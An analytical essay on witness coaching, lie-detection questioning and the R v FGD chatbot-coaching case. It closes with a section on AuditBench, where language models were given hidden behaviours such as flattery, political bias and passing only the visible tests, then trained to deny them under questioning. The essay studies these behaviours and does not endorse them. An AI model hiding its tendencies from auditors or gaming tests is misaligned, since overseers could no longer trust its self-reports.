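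Learning the criteria raised people's scores in every age group except 6 to 8, where the liars did not get the same instructions. *Will the truth come out?* (Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues, 2002), an earlier experiment with the same blackboard event, found that truth-tellers scored higher than liars only when the liars had not learned the criteria.

Liars probably had more to gain from preparation here. Someone who really played the game can remember what people said and what went wrong, so her statement tends to meet the criteria without help, while a liar has to be told what to add. Preparation is most likely to favour liars when a test rewards something that truthful people already do.

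Honest witnesses often fail in cross-examination too, so they also have room to improve. That may be why practice helped the children in the computer-game experiment keep to both their true answers and their lies. How much each group gains in court may therefore depend on what the jury looks for. If most honest witnesses already tell a consistent story but get flustered by double negatives, rehearsing the story would mainly help liars, while advice about double negatives could help honest witnesses a lot.

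### Whether adults are different

Defenders of preparation can reply that children are a poor guide to adults, because lying requires a person to hold back the true answer, and this gets easier with age. Department of Justice Canada's *Children's cognitive abilities and their impact on children's evidence* describes how inhibitory control, the ability to hold back the first response that comes to mind, keeps improving into adulthood. Researchers have linked weak inhibitory control to young children's tendency to let slip the truth about their misdeeds.

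Adult liars may gain little from preparation. If most of them already hold firm under cross-examination without it, honest adults who get confused have more to gain, and preparation would raise the ratio of truth-tellers to liars among witnesses who hold firm.

But adults may also be better at using what they learn. In the 2015 experiment, readers believed 35% of the coached lies from children aged 5 to 7 and 67% of those from children aged 11 to 14. Belief in uncoached lies rose much less with age, from 40% to 49%. If the trend continued, coached adults would be very convincing liars. But each group had eight children, so this is weak evidence about adults.

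The children also had different motives from adults who lie in court. They lied because a parent or researcher asked them to, and some may have given way because they wanted to please the next adult who questioned them. An adult who lies in court usually has her own reason for lying and could be prosecuted if she admits it, so she has grounds to resist whether or not she has practised.

Some direct evidence comes from adults. Both blackboard experiments used university students, and in the 2002 experiment the liars were among those who benefited from learning the criteria. Warren and colleagues also describe a large 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, which found that people judging whether other adults were lying were right 54% of the time on average, and did worse when the liars had had a chance to prepare. This agrees with the research on children, but the review covered many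 kinds of lies, mostly told without anything like a cross-examination.

Other experiments with adults did not include deliberate liars. The mistaken witnesses in the 1981 study of the prosecutor's briefing were sincere, and the mock defendants whose delivery improved with training were innocent.

None of this research compares prepared adult liars with prepared adult truth-tellers under the same cross-examination. To do that, researchers could show a staged theft to some adults and ask others to invent an account of it. Half of each group would practise answering likely questions with a lawyer. A barrister who did not know who had prepared would cross-examine everyone, and mock jurors would decide whom to believe.

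To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share of liars who hold firm, the experiment would need about 90 prepared liars and 90 unprepared ones. Showing that preparation helped liars and truth-tellers by different amounts would require even more people.

### When only the liars practise

All these comparisons assume that truth-tellers and liars have the same preparation, but in real cases they may not. Warren and colleagues point out that truthful children may have less coaching than children who mean to deceive, or none. An honest adult may also think she has nothing to rehearse.

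In the 2015 figures, readers believed 48.4% of the uncoached true accounts and 57.0% of the coached false ones, a ratio of 0.85. When the truthful children were coached too, the ratio was 0.99. In the 2012 experiment, the ratio for uncoached truths and coached lies was lower, at 0.64. Where liars have been coached, preparing honest witnesses too would stop the test from favouring liars, but it would not make the test good.

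Suppose the inaccurate witnesses in the invented example are liars who have already practised at home, so that 50% of them hold firm instead of 30%. If 60% of the unprepared truth-tellers hold firm, they are 1.2 times as likely to do so as the liars. If a court then offers everyone a course that raises the truth-tellers' figure to 80% but doesn't help the liars, the truth-tellers become 1.6 times as likely to hold firm.

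How far this supports preparation depends on how many liars practise without official help, and on how much a course would add to that practice. If few practise, a course for everyone would mostly give new help to liars and truth-tellers alike. Nobody has good figures on this, partly because a liar who has rehearsed in secret is unlikely to admit it.

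## Whether unfamiliar questions get past preparation

Even if practice helps liars as much as truth-tellers, a witness can practise only for the questions she expects. Anna may have rehearsed her answers about how far away she stood, how dark it was and how long she saw the thief's face. The defence lawyer could instead ask who was sitting at the table next to the laptop bag. If preparation consists of memorised answers, a good examiner can get around it by asking about something else.

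### Learned answers and a learned habit

Preparation can give a witness set answers. Anna might learn to say "He was right under the lamp" whenever someone mentions the dark. It can also give her a general habit of expecting contradiction, comparing each suggestion with her account and disagreeing when the two don't match.

Unfamiliar questions can help show whether Anna has learned only specific answers or a habit of resisting challenges. If she has learned only answers, she should do no better on new questions than a witness who never prepared. If she has learned the habit, she should resist an unfamiliar challenge about as well as a practised one. Rehearsing her own evidence with a lawyer could teach her both.

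The practice session for children uses an unrelated topic, so it cannot supply answers about the event. But a child might still learn set replies to particular kinds of challenge. For example, she might learn how to respond when an adult suggests that someone told her what to say, but not when the adult suggests that she has mixed up two days. Early tests of the session couldn't rule this out, because the researchers used the same challenges in the practice and in the cross-examination.

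Researchers at Otago then varied the challenges. Police officers staged an event for 132 children aged 6 to 11, who answered questions about it one or two days later and were cross-examined after six to eight weeks. A week before the cross-examination, some had the practice session. Half of these children practised on the challenges they would later meet, and the other half on entirely different ones. Both groups did better than children who had no session.

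This supports the explanation that practice builds a habit, because set replies would have helped only the children whose challenges matched those they had practised. Matching may still add a benefit that the experiment was too small to detect. If the three groups were equal in size, each had 44 children, which is enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 of a standard deviation or more.

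The result is encouraging for honest witnesses, since nobody can predict exactly what a lawyer will ask. But these children were trying to be accurate, and the experiment with children coached to lie suggests that the session can also help a child keep up a lie. If children who are lying also carry the habit over to new challenges, a lawyer will not expose a practised liar just by telling her in a new way that she is wrong.

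A lying witness can respond to "You're mistaken, aren't you?" by standing firm, but that doesn't answer a question that asks for new information, such as who was sitting at the next table.

### The lunch that never happened

In *Outsmarting the Liars*, a review of ways to question suspected liars, Vrij, Granhag and colleagues explain why requests for information might work. Planning makes lying easier only if the liar guesses the questions correctly. When asked for an unexpected detail, a truth-teller can search her memory, but a liar has to invent an answer on the spot.

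Several of the same psychologists tested this in 2009 with pairs of people. Some pairs had lunch together at a restaurant, and others only pretended that they had. Every pair had time to prepare before an interviewer questioned the partners separately. The interviewer began with predictable questions, such as what they did in the restaurant, and later asked where the closest diners had sat and which partner had finished eating first. The interviewer also asked each person to sketch the restaurant's layout. Participants confirmed afterwards that the requests for sketches and the questions about positions had surprised them.

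The researchers then tried to tell lying pairs from truthful ones by how well the partners' answers agreed. They did no better than chance with the expected questions, but classified up to 80% of pairs correctly with the unexpected ones. According to Bennett & Bennett (2009), a trial lawyer's blog, they correctly identified 60% of truth-tellers and 80% of liars from answers about positions, and 80% of truth-tellers and 75% of liars from the drawings. If a pair passes by being classed as truthful, the diagnostic ratio is 3 for the questions about positions and 3.2 for the drawings.

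The blog also quotes the researchers on an earlier study in which lying pairs were more consistent than truthful ones, probably because the liars had prepared. A lawyer who treats agreement between two witnesses as a sign of honesty could therefore believe a pair who rehearsed a false story.

A reader of the blog pointed out that the questions about positions would catch many honest people. If 10 people in 100 are lying, the test flags 8 of them, but it also flags 36 of the 90 who are telling the truth, so about four in five of the people it flags are honest.

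Later experiments extended the method to people questioned alone. In *Sorting the liars from the truth tellers* (Lancaster, Vrij and colleagues, 2013), 40 people performed five tasks in a room, while 40 liars watched the room through a window and later claimed to have done five tasks there. The interviewer followed each predictable question with one that required a different perspective in space or time. The liars gave fewer visual and spatial details when the questions were unpredictable.

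Drawing can also reveal what a liar has left out. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues describe an experiment in which 31 people went on a mission to collect a decoder from another "agent". When asked to draw the place where they had received it, 12 of the 15 truth-tellers included the other agent, but only 2 of the 16 liars did. When asked to describe the place in words, 8 truth-tellers and 2 liars mentioned the agent. A liar who has prepared a convincing description of a place may not have imagined anyone in it.

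### Can a listener tell?

Differences that researchers find by comparing answers may not help someone decide whom to believe. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, tested this with 120 students. Half ran an errand that involved collecting box files from a distant campus building. The other half received the same instructions and map, and had five minutes to prepare a story that they had run the errand.

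Ten trained doctoral students conducted the interviews and judged whether each person was lying. In some interviews, they asked only predictable questions. In others, they added surprise questions, either about how the person had planned the errand or about space and time, such as where the boxes were in relation to the door. Later, 111 visitors to a university open day read some of the transcripts and also judged whether each person was lying.

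| Who judged, and on which questions | True accounts believed | False accounts believed | Diagnostic ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewers, expected | 75% | 80% | 0.94 |
| Interviewers, planning | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Interviewers, space and time | 75% | 45% | 1.67 |
| Readers, expected | 60% | 57% | 1.05 |
| Readers, planning | 58% | 42% | 1.38 |
| Readers, space and time | 67% | 30% | 2.23 |

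Questions about space and time made the liars less believable without making the truth-tellers less so. But each of the interviewers' percentages comes from only 20 interviews, and their overall accuracy on these questions, 65%, could have been due to chance. The readers' accuracy, 68%, was clearly better than chance.

The interviewers often relied on demeanour, such as eye contact, which the readers could not see. The interviewers' judgments were slightly more accurate when they gave more reasons based on what the person had said. A jury also watches the witness, so demeanour may distract it in the same way.

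The experiment also found that surprise questions were more demanding for both liars and truth-tellers, by about the same amount. This casts doubt on the usual explanation, that such questions are harder only for liars. Parkhouse and Ormerod warn that careless use of them could lead an interviewer to mistake honest people for liars.

In *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket When You Were Stung by a Bee?*, Liu, Granhag and colleagues (2010) found that children's willingness to answer unexpected questions helped to distinguish liars from truth-tellers. But adults who watched the children answer these questions were no better at telling the two apart than adults who watched them answer expected ones.

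Reviews that pool many experiments disagree about how large the benefit is. Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017), in *A cognitive approach to lie detection*, reported 71% accuracy for a group of methods that includes unexpected questions, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach to lie detection*, objected that this comparison mixed human judgments with statistical sorting, and argued that the true advantage was much smaller. The reply, *A re-analysis that supports our main results*, rejected the criticisms but described the improvement as modest.

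For a jury, the figures on human judgment are more useful. Mac Giolla and Luke's *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?* (2020) reports that people were right 52% of the time when they did not know what to look for and 76% when researchers had told them what to look for. A lawyer could tell jurors in a closing speech which answers to compare, but the other side's lawyer would give them reasons not to.

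Even the 76% may be too high, because Mac Giolla and Luke found signs that journals had published favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones. Brennen and Magnussen (2022) add, in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, that people in these experiments often judge several accounts of the same kind and so learn what a normal one looks like. A juror who hears only Anna describe the terrace has no similar account to compare hers with. Brennen and Magnussen conclude that unexpected questions are not ready for practical use.

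### Holding back the evidence

An interviewer can also ask ordinary questions but hide what the police already know. Sukumar, Wade and Hodgson (2016), in *Strategic disclosure of evidence*, give the example of a suspect whose fingerprints are on the steering wheel of a stolen car. If the police tell him about the prints at the start, he can invent an innocent reason for touching the wheel. With late disclosure, they first ask for his account and rule out other explanations for the prints. If he says he has never been inside the car, the fingerprints contradict him.

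This works because guilty people tend to avoid or deny anything incriminating, while innocent people tend to say what happened. A liar can prepare thoroughly and still choose the wrong story because he doesn't know which facts it has to fit.

In an experiment that Vrij, Granhag and colleagues describe, interviewers trained in this method judged correctly 85.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% for untrained interviewers, who questioned suspects in their own way. The interviewers were police trainees, and the suspects were students, some of whom had stolen a wallet in a mock crime.

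Oleszkiewicz (2021), in *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects*, also found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers revealed it late or gradually than when they revealed it early. Oleszkiewicz warns that small studies may have exaggerated some effects. In *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength* (2024), late disclosure again produced more contradictions, both with the evidence and within the suspect's account.

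Brennen and Magnussen think the best current advice for interviewers is to let the suspect give a free account, then disclose the evidence late and gradually. This has an advantage over surprise questions, because a listener can compare the suspect's account with evidence such as a fingerprint instead of judging whether an answer sounds invented. However, a contradiction doesn't prove guilt. Sukumar and colleagues note that innocent suspects can misremember, or lie to hide something unrelated to the crime. Lawyers also object that withholding evidence keeps them from advising a suspect properly and adds to the pressure of being in custody.

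### From the interview room to the trial

Late disclosure is much harder at trial. The prosecution normally has to show the defence its evidence beforehand, so a lying defendant can fit his story to the fingerprints. The defence usually has to reveal less, so it might surprise Anna with a photograph of the terrace. But if her side knows about the photograph, English and American lawyers may tell her it conflicts with her account.

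The method is therefore most useful before a witness or suspect prepares for court. If a suspect told the police on tape that he had never been in the car, later rehearsal cannot change the recording. A cross-examiner can put the denial to him at trial, although he will have had time to think of an excuse for it.

A lawyer can ask surprise questions without secret evidence, but most of a cross-examination is predictable. Anyone who knows that Anna identified a stranger at night can guess that the lawyer will ask about light and distance. Cross-examiners also usually ask leading questions, whereas the experiments asked people to supply details. A liar can answer "The next table was empty, wasn't it?" without inventing anything. To make a liar invent details, the lawyer has to ask an open question, which risks an answer that helps the other side. The lawyer also needs something to compare the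 answer with, such as a second witness or a plan of the café.

Witnesses may also adapt. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues argue that the method should be immune to countermeasures because a question a liar has prepared for is by definition anticipated. But the cross-examining lawyer doesn't know what the witness has practised. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* says that people devise countermeasures once a new method becomes known, and names rehearsal as a likely one. A lawyer preparing a witness could read about the restaurant experiment and have the witness practise drawing the scene. Two liars could also describe a real lunch from another day, so they would know where everyone sat.

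Delay can make honest witnesses seem more deceptive. The students in the campus experiment had just finished their errand, but Anna may testify a year after the theft and not remember who sat at the next table. In an experiment with mock suspects, laypeople rated truth-tellers as more deceptive when the questioning took place two months after the mock crime rather than soon after it. They still rated liars as more deceptive than truth-tellers at both times.

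Anna may honestly answer "I don't know", as familiarisation teaches her to do when it is true. But asking unfamiliar questions relies partly on that answer looking suspicious when the question concerns something central. If jurors treat the answer as evasion, they will penalise honest witnesses who follow the advice, but if they accept it, liars can use it too.

Surprise questions also don't help much if Anna is mistaken rather than lying. She was at the café, so she can draw the terrace and say where the tables stood even if she picked out the wrong man. Her good answers might make the jury trust the identification more. New questions could still reveal some doubt, because students in Shaw and McClure's experiments were less confident about answers to new questions than about answers they had given before. But the lawyer has to challenge the identification itself at some point, and Anna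 is most likely to have practised that answer.

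## Whether a court can repair the damage once coaching is known

If new questions can't reliably get past a witness's preparation, a court may still find out how the witness prepared and try to allow for it. English judges believe that juries can usually do this, and in June 2026 the Court of Appeal applied that view to the case of a witness who had prepared with an AI chatbot. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that people react strongly when they learn that a confident witness got something wrong, but much less when they learn only that someone influenced the witness.

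### The chatbot's 24 questions

In *R v FGD*, the defendant was tried for rape. The only prosecution witness was the complainant, whom the judges call "they" to protect their identity. The complainant had previously had casual sex with the defendant and was under the influence of alcohol and drugs on the night of the alleged rape. The prosecution said the complainant would not have consented and was in no state to do so. The defence denied penetration and argued that, if it had happened, the complainant had consented.

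The coaching came to light by accident. During cross-examination, the defence lawyer challenged the complainant about where they had been at a particular time that evening. The complainant went home, searched their cloud storage and returned the next day with screenshots. The defence then asked to see everything on the phone, and the trial judge agreed. The download contained two documents with a summary of what the complainant remembered, followed by 24 likely cross-examination questions and suggested answers, under headings such as "On Consent and Capacity".

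The complainant said that they had "put stuff into AI" to prepare for court. The defence did not accept that a chatbot rather than a person had written the documents, but the appeal went ahead on the basis that a chatbot had.

The text was encouraging as well as detailed. It advised the complainant to have someone with them and promised a summary that would show "how strong and consistent your account actually is". Mistaken witnesses become more confident when someone praises their choice, so the encouragement could matter as much as the suggested answers.

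The trial judge decided that this was coaching and that a fair trial was now impossible. He ordered a stay, which halts a prosecution, after the prosecutor appeared to concede that there was no alternative. The prosecution appealed, and on 4 June 2026 the appeal judges reversed the ruling and ordered a retrial.

### Why the judges thought a jury could cope

On appeal, the prosecution's barrister, Paul Jarvis, accepted that the documents were a forbidden form of coaching but listed other things the trial judge could have done. The judge could have given the defence time to investigate, started again with a new jury, or excluded the complainant's evidence. He could also have given the jury the documents, let the defence question the complainant about them, and given the jury a strong direction on how to treat the evidence.

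The defence barrister, Whitehouse, replied that excluding the only prosecution witness's evidence would end the case as surely as a stay. The dispute was therefore about whether a jury could make allowance for the coaching.

The judges thought a court could repair the damage, largely because the complainant's main evidence was a video interview with the police. The complainant had apparently recorded it some years before the trial, shortly after first reporting the allegation and long before using the chatbot. If so, the coaching could have affected only the answers in cross-examination. There were also text messages to friends from the time.

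The judges also pointed out that coaching usually happens in private, so nobody can find out exactly what the coach suggested. In this case, the jury could read everything the chatbot had given the complainant. A direction like the one in *Momodou*, the case about the Yarl's Wood officers, could deal with the remaining damage.

The written record was incomplete, though, because the judges did not know what the complainant had typed into the chatbot. They could not tell from the output alone whether a suggested answer reworded the complainant's own evidence or was made up by the chatbot. The defence also obtained the documents only because the complainant had gone looking for something else. If a witness deletes the conversation or rehearses aloud with a friend, there is no record for a jury to read.

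### Which answers were the witness's own?

Whitehouse argued at trial that no amount of cross-examination could separate the complainant's own evidence from somebody else's. On appeal he added that the suggested answers concerned the central issues in the case, so a jury could not work out how much they had influenced the complainant.

The recorded interview partly answers this objection. If the complainant said something to the police and repeated it in court, the chatbot did not supply it. But a defence lawyer cross-examines partly to ask questions the police did not, and the jury has no earlier answers to compare with those given in court. Those may also be the answers the complainant had practised.

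The interview records what the complainant said years earlier, but not whether it was true. Cross-examination is the trial's main way of testing whether it was. If jurors discount the coached answers, they are left with an account that the defence has not properly tested, but if they accept the answers, they may be relying partly on the chatbot. The appeal judges did not discuss this difficulty.

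Judges in civil cases, who usually decide the facts without a jury, have sometimes been more cautious. Reed Smith's *A(I) believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*, a law firm's commentary, describes a court that treated witnesses' evidence with caution because it could not be sure their written statements were in their own words. The firm adds that, once someone has used AI, a court may be unable to tell a cosmetic edit from a change of substance. Bristows reports that the court rejected all the evidence of the witness with smart glasses, including his written statement. Unlike the complainant in *FGD*, however, he had received help while answering.

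### The warning about AI, and what has followed

The appeal judges warned witnesses on both sides against using AI to prepare to give evidence, and said that in an extreme case a court might have to consider excluding the evidence. For complainants in sexual cases, using AI may also lead to a more intrusive search of their online activity and make personal information public in a way they never expected. The judges were concerned about how much of the complainant's phone the trial judge had opened to inspection, although the search had produced highly relevant documents.

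They made no exception for familiarisation. An English lawyer may explain to a witness what a leading question is, and a chatbot could do the same for Anna without affecting her evidence. But no trainer would be there to stop Anna if she started discussing the real case, so a blanket warning may be safer than asking her to judge where familiarisation ends.

The judges suggested that police chiefs, the Crown Prosecution Service and the committee responsible for criminal procedure rules consider how to regulate AI in criminal cases. The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, made a detailed proposal for civil cases in October 2026. Factual witnesses would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing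 On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers are unsure what "influenced" means, and that even routine preparation and research might count.

Such a declaration would not have revealed the coaching in *FGD*, even if it had applied to criminal trials. The complainant could truthfully have said that AI had no part in the police interview. The coaching concerned the spoken answers, which a declaration about a written statement does not cover.

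Four days after the judgment, IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reported that police in England and Wales had also paused their own use of AI in court statements, because of concerns about accuracy rather than coaching. In Australia, Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), from the Queensland Law Society's journal, advises lawyers to keep the first draft of any statement they tidy up with a chatbot, so that they can show the editing added nothing false.

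### What the Momodou jury heard

The jury in *Momodou* heard unusually strong criticism of the training. The two sides agreed as a fact that it had been "wholly inappropriate and improper". The judge told the jury that he shared this view, and that witness training was unlawful and had no place in the country.

The Court of Appeal trusted the jury when it upheld the convictions in 2005. The judges said experience showed that jurors have a strong sense of fairness and "lean over backwards" to keep the prosecution from benefiting from anything unfair. The judges thought a trial could almost always deal with even great difficulties for the defence, provided the jury knew about them.

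The comparison with *FGD* is only partly reassuring. The *Momodou* trial judge withdrew the case against one defendant from the jury, and that case had rested largely on evidence from trained witnesses. In *FGD*, the whole prosecution case came from one coached witness. The early interview may justify treating the complainant's case differently, but the 2026 judges had no further details of the withdrawn case and did not compare the two.

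The words that the 2026 judges quote from the *Momodou* direction also condemn the training more than they explain its effects. A juror who disapproves of Group 4 may still believe an officer who seems honest and sure. To allow for coaching, even fair-minded jurors need to know that it can make sincere witnesses more convincing without making them more accurate.

### When a confident witness makes a mistake

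Some evidence indicates that jurors treat confidence more critically than the experiments on rehearsal suggest. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that witnesses who made errors lost more credibility if they had been confident about them.

Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the two experiments. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a transcript about a theft on a university campus. When the key witness made no mistake, students found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one. When the witness mistakenly said that the thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said, students found the confident witness less credible. They were as likely to reach a guilty verdict when a hesitant prosecution witness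 made the mistake as when a confident one made none.

In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. After that, they found the hesitant one more credible.

In a 2008 follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain that people treat a witness's confidence as a sign of being right only when they have no better information. Once they can see how well that confidence matches the facts, they judge the witness by the match instead.

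Rehearsal may backfire. Suppose Anna has practised saying that the thief's jacket was definitely green, but camera footage shows it was black. The jury may trust her less than if she had said she thought it was green.

But this protects a defendant only if someone can prove an error. A coached witness may make fewer provable errors, because a coach can point out contradictions beforehand. Accurate witnesses can also lose credibility this way. In the car accident experiment, the mistake had nothing to do with the accident, yet it changed which witness people found more credible. Even if Anna picked the right man, a confident mistake about his jacket could lead the jury to reject her identification. These reactions help the jury tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones only if the mistaken ones make more errors that a lawyer can expose.

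The evidence is also limited. The first experiment had only about 12 students per version of the transcript, and they read the testimony instead of watching a witness. A lawyer who knew of the findings could advise a witness to sound unsure about minor details and certain about the main one.

### When a witness admits the influence

A jury in a case like *FGD* may learn only that something could have influenced the witness, and may never learn of a definite error. The 2022 experiment by Lebensfeld and Smalarz is closer to that situation, although it used praise after an identification, not coaching.

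An examiner first asked the witnesses whether anyone had told them anything about their choice. If they had heard praise, the examiner asked whether it had affected their reports of how certain they had been, how good their view had been and how much attention they had paid. Finally, the examiner told them that research had found that such remarks inflate all three reports, and asked whether this might have happened to them.

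Under this cross-examination, all 64 of these witnesses reported the praise, and 92% eventually admitted that it might have influenced them. Each mock juror then judged four witnesses, with or without seeing the cross-examinations.

| Praise and cross-examination | Accurate witnesses believed | Mistaken witnesses believed | Diagnostic ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No praise, jurors saw no cross-examination | 66% | 36% | 1.8 |
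| No praise, jurors saw cross-examination | 75% | 30% | 2.5 |
| Praise, jurors saw no cross-examination | 64% | 53% | 1.2 |
| Praise, jurors saw cross-examination | 72% | 61% | 1.2 |

Cross-examination made no statistically significant difference. Belief in mistaken witnesses who had received praise was 8 percentage points higher when jurors saw the admissions. With 64 jurors in each group, the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 25. A modest reduction in belief is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

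The witnesses could not tell how far the praise had affected them. Those who denied that it had changed their certainty rated their certainty 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.4 for those who admitted that it might have and 6.3 for those who received no praise. This supports Whitehouse's argument, because a witness may sincerely deny a real influence, and a jury cannot correct for it by asking the witness.

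Lebensfeld and Smalarz suggest that the jurors may not have realised how much damage praise can do, and may also have taken it as evidence that the witness was right. In a related study by Kylie Kulak and Smalarz, some people watched a video of the line-up. Seeing the person in charge influence the witness made viewers more alert to the problem, which lowered their belief in the witness, but watching the video also raised that belief directly.

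Something similar could happen if a jury reads the documents in *FGD*. Jurors might notice the suggested answers and become suspicious, but they would also read an orderly version of the complainant's account, introduced as strong and consistent. Nobody has tested which effect would be larger.

The experiment did not include a judge's direction, so it does not show that one would fail. The jurors also heard no closing speeches and did not discuss the case with one another. A direction might help if it told jurors plainly not to rely on a witness's confidence at trial. But the jurors who saw the cross-examinations heard the examiner summarise the research, with no detectable effect. Lebensfeld and Smalarz suggest calling an expert witness to explain the problem, but note that researchers have not yet established how much this helps.

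### Going back to the first record

A more promising remedy is for the jury to rely on what the witness said before the coaching, as the appeal judges proposed with the interview in *FGD*. That way, no one has to estimate the effect of the coaching.

The Court of Appeal took the same approach in *R v Gibson* in September 2026, in a case with no jury. Dolan and Hill (2026) explain in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* that a police officer had put a victim's interview into Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and asked for the "most tear-jerking" statement possible to secure the highest sentence. The sentencing judge had relied on only two facts from the statement, that the offender wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he would kill her. The appeal judges found that the AI statement had not increased the sentence, because she had said both in her original interview,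 but they called the officer's conduct "deplorable".

For eyewitnesses, the first record should include how sure they were. Wixted and Wells argue that confidence is a highly reliable guide to accuracy only on the first test of a witness's memory, before other people have had much chance to affect it. Their example is Ronald Cotton, whom Jennifer Thompson identified at a 1985 trial as her rapist. She was confident in court, but when she first saw his photograph she had hesitated for almost five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." Her confidence grew after the police confirmed her choice. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

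Like him, most people who were misidentified by eyewitnesses and later cleared by DNA evidence had been identified with low confidence at first. Wixted and Wells say that initial doubt is a warning even when the witness had a good view in good light. If Anna told the police that she was "fairly sure", the jury should give those words more weight than a firm answer she has practised since.

Some American courts have missed this distinction. New Jersey's directions describe confidence as generally unreliable, and Georgia's highest court told judges to stop inviting jurors to consider it. These approaches might reduce the harm from rehearsed confidence, but they could also lead a jury to ignore the doubt that a witness like Thompson expressed at the start. Massachusetts comes closer to recognizing the distinction by telling jurors to be especially wary when a witness did not express the same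 certainty at the first identification.

An early record would also help judges decide whether to exclude an identification. Lebensfeld and Smalarz explain that in most American states, a judge who finds that the police used suggestive methods then considers five signs of reliability, including the witness's confidence, view and attention. The witness reports all three, and suggestive methods can inflate those reports, making an identification look reliable when the methods should count against it.

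The remedy works only if the police record the first identification well. They need to place only one suspect among people who look similar, use an officer who does not influence the witness, and write down the witness's confidence at once. Anna's first recorded confidence may already be too high if an officer smiled when she pointed to the suspect, or if a friend showed her the defendant's photograph before she met the police.

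*The Curious Complexity between Confidence and Accuracy in Reports from Memory* (2013) warns that witnesses make some confident mistakes even under good procedures, and advises courts to treat eyewitness testimony as only one fallible sign of guilt. Anna might have been certain of the wrong man from the moment she saw his photograph, long before anyone helped her prepare.

An early record is even less useful against lies. Wixted and Wells assume the witness is honest when they treat initial confidence as a guide to accuracy. If Anna invented her story, her first statement to the police could be just as false and confident as her testimony in court.

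## AI models trained not to admit a hidden behaviour

Developers also test AI models by questioning them, and training can prepare a model for those questions as rehearsal prepares a witness. Researchers have studied this by giving language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, particular behaviours and then training the models to deny them. Direct questions then almost never revealed the behaviours, but some were still easy to see in the models' ordinary replies.

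### Why developers ask, and how training can spoil the answer

A language model learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, so its developer cannot know in advance everything it will do. It may have picked up a tendency that nobody intended, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. Developers therefore audit models for worrying tendencies before release. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes such audits as one part of oversight, along with monitoring models in use and investigating incidents.

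The easiest check is to ask the model about itself. A developer can phrase a question such as "Do you treat some users differently from others?" in thousands of ways and compare the replies.

Suppose a model admits that it favours some users, and the developer trains it until it stops giving that answer. The training may have removed the favouritism or only the admission. The model answers "No" in both cases, so the developer can no longer find out by asking. A developer could accidentally remove only the admission by rewarding answers that sound safe. Training a model against a lie detector, which estimates from the model's internal activity whether an answer is deceptive, carries a similar risk.

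Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that made it fail. Developers normally use it to fix a fault, for example by finding requests that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions and training it to refuse them. But if they count confessing to a fault as a failure, the same technique produces a model that hides the fault.

### 56 models with known behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a set of models for practising audits. They knew each model's hidden behaviour, just as researchers who stage a theft know what happened, so they could check whether an investigator had found it.

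The researchers started with Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download, and chose 14 behaviours to implant. Some are obvious, such as flattering every user or growing more excitable as a conversation goes on. Others appear only in certain situations. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses foreign policy. Another, given a programming problem with no solution, writes code that passes only the tests it can see and presents it as a complete answer.

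The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on example conversations in which an assistant behaved that way, and others on invented documents that mostly described the behaviour, such as accounts of researchers discovering that the model had it.

The researchers then trained the models on questions that had drawn confessions. They used a milder method, in which a model learns to imitate replies without an admission, and a stronger one called KTO, in which it also learns which replies to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training against confession produced 56 models. All 56 still showed their behaviours far more than the original Llama model did, so the training against confession had not removed the behaviours.

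### How often the models confessed

The researchers measured confessions on held-out questions, which they had not used in training. If a denial counts as passing the test, and if an ordinary model always denies a behaviour it does not have, the results imply these diagnostic ratios:

| Source of the behaviour | Confessed before adversarial training | Confessed after the stronger method | Ratio before | Ratio after |
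|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example conversations | about 9% | about 1% | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Documents | about 51% | about 2% | 2.04 | 1.02 |

Before the models were trained not to admit the behaviour, a denial from a document-trained model was some evidence that it didn't have the behaviour, because models that did denied it only about half the time. After the training, a denial was almost no evidence. For models that had learned from conversations, denials were weak evidence even before the training. The researchers were surprised that these models confessed at all, since nobody had trained them to describe what they did.

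The questions were new to the models, so they had learned to deny the behaviour more generally rather than just memorising replies to particular wordings. But the questions still asked the models about themselves, so the result doesn't show whether a different kind of question would reveal the behaviour.

Asking many questions might also help. If a model confessed in answer to 2% of questions at random, someone who asked 50 of them would have a 64% chance of hearing at least one confession. The chance is probably lower for some models, because 2% is an average and one model may deny everything while another confesses fairly often. A single confession among 49 denials would also be hard to interpret. When the researchers artificially pushed models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they did not have.

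These confession rates come from the first version of the models. The researchers later found that an error in the data for the stronger method had taught some models to add an imaginary user's reply after their own. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. The investigation results below come from the corrected set of models.

### The investigator

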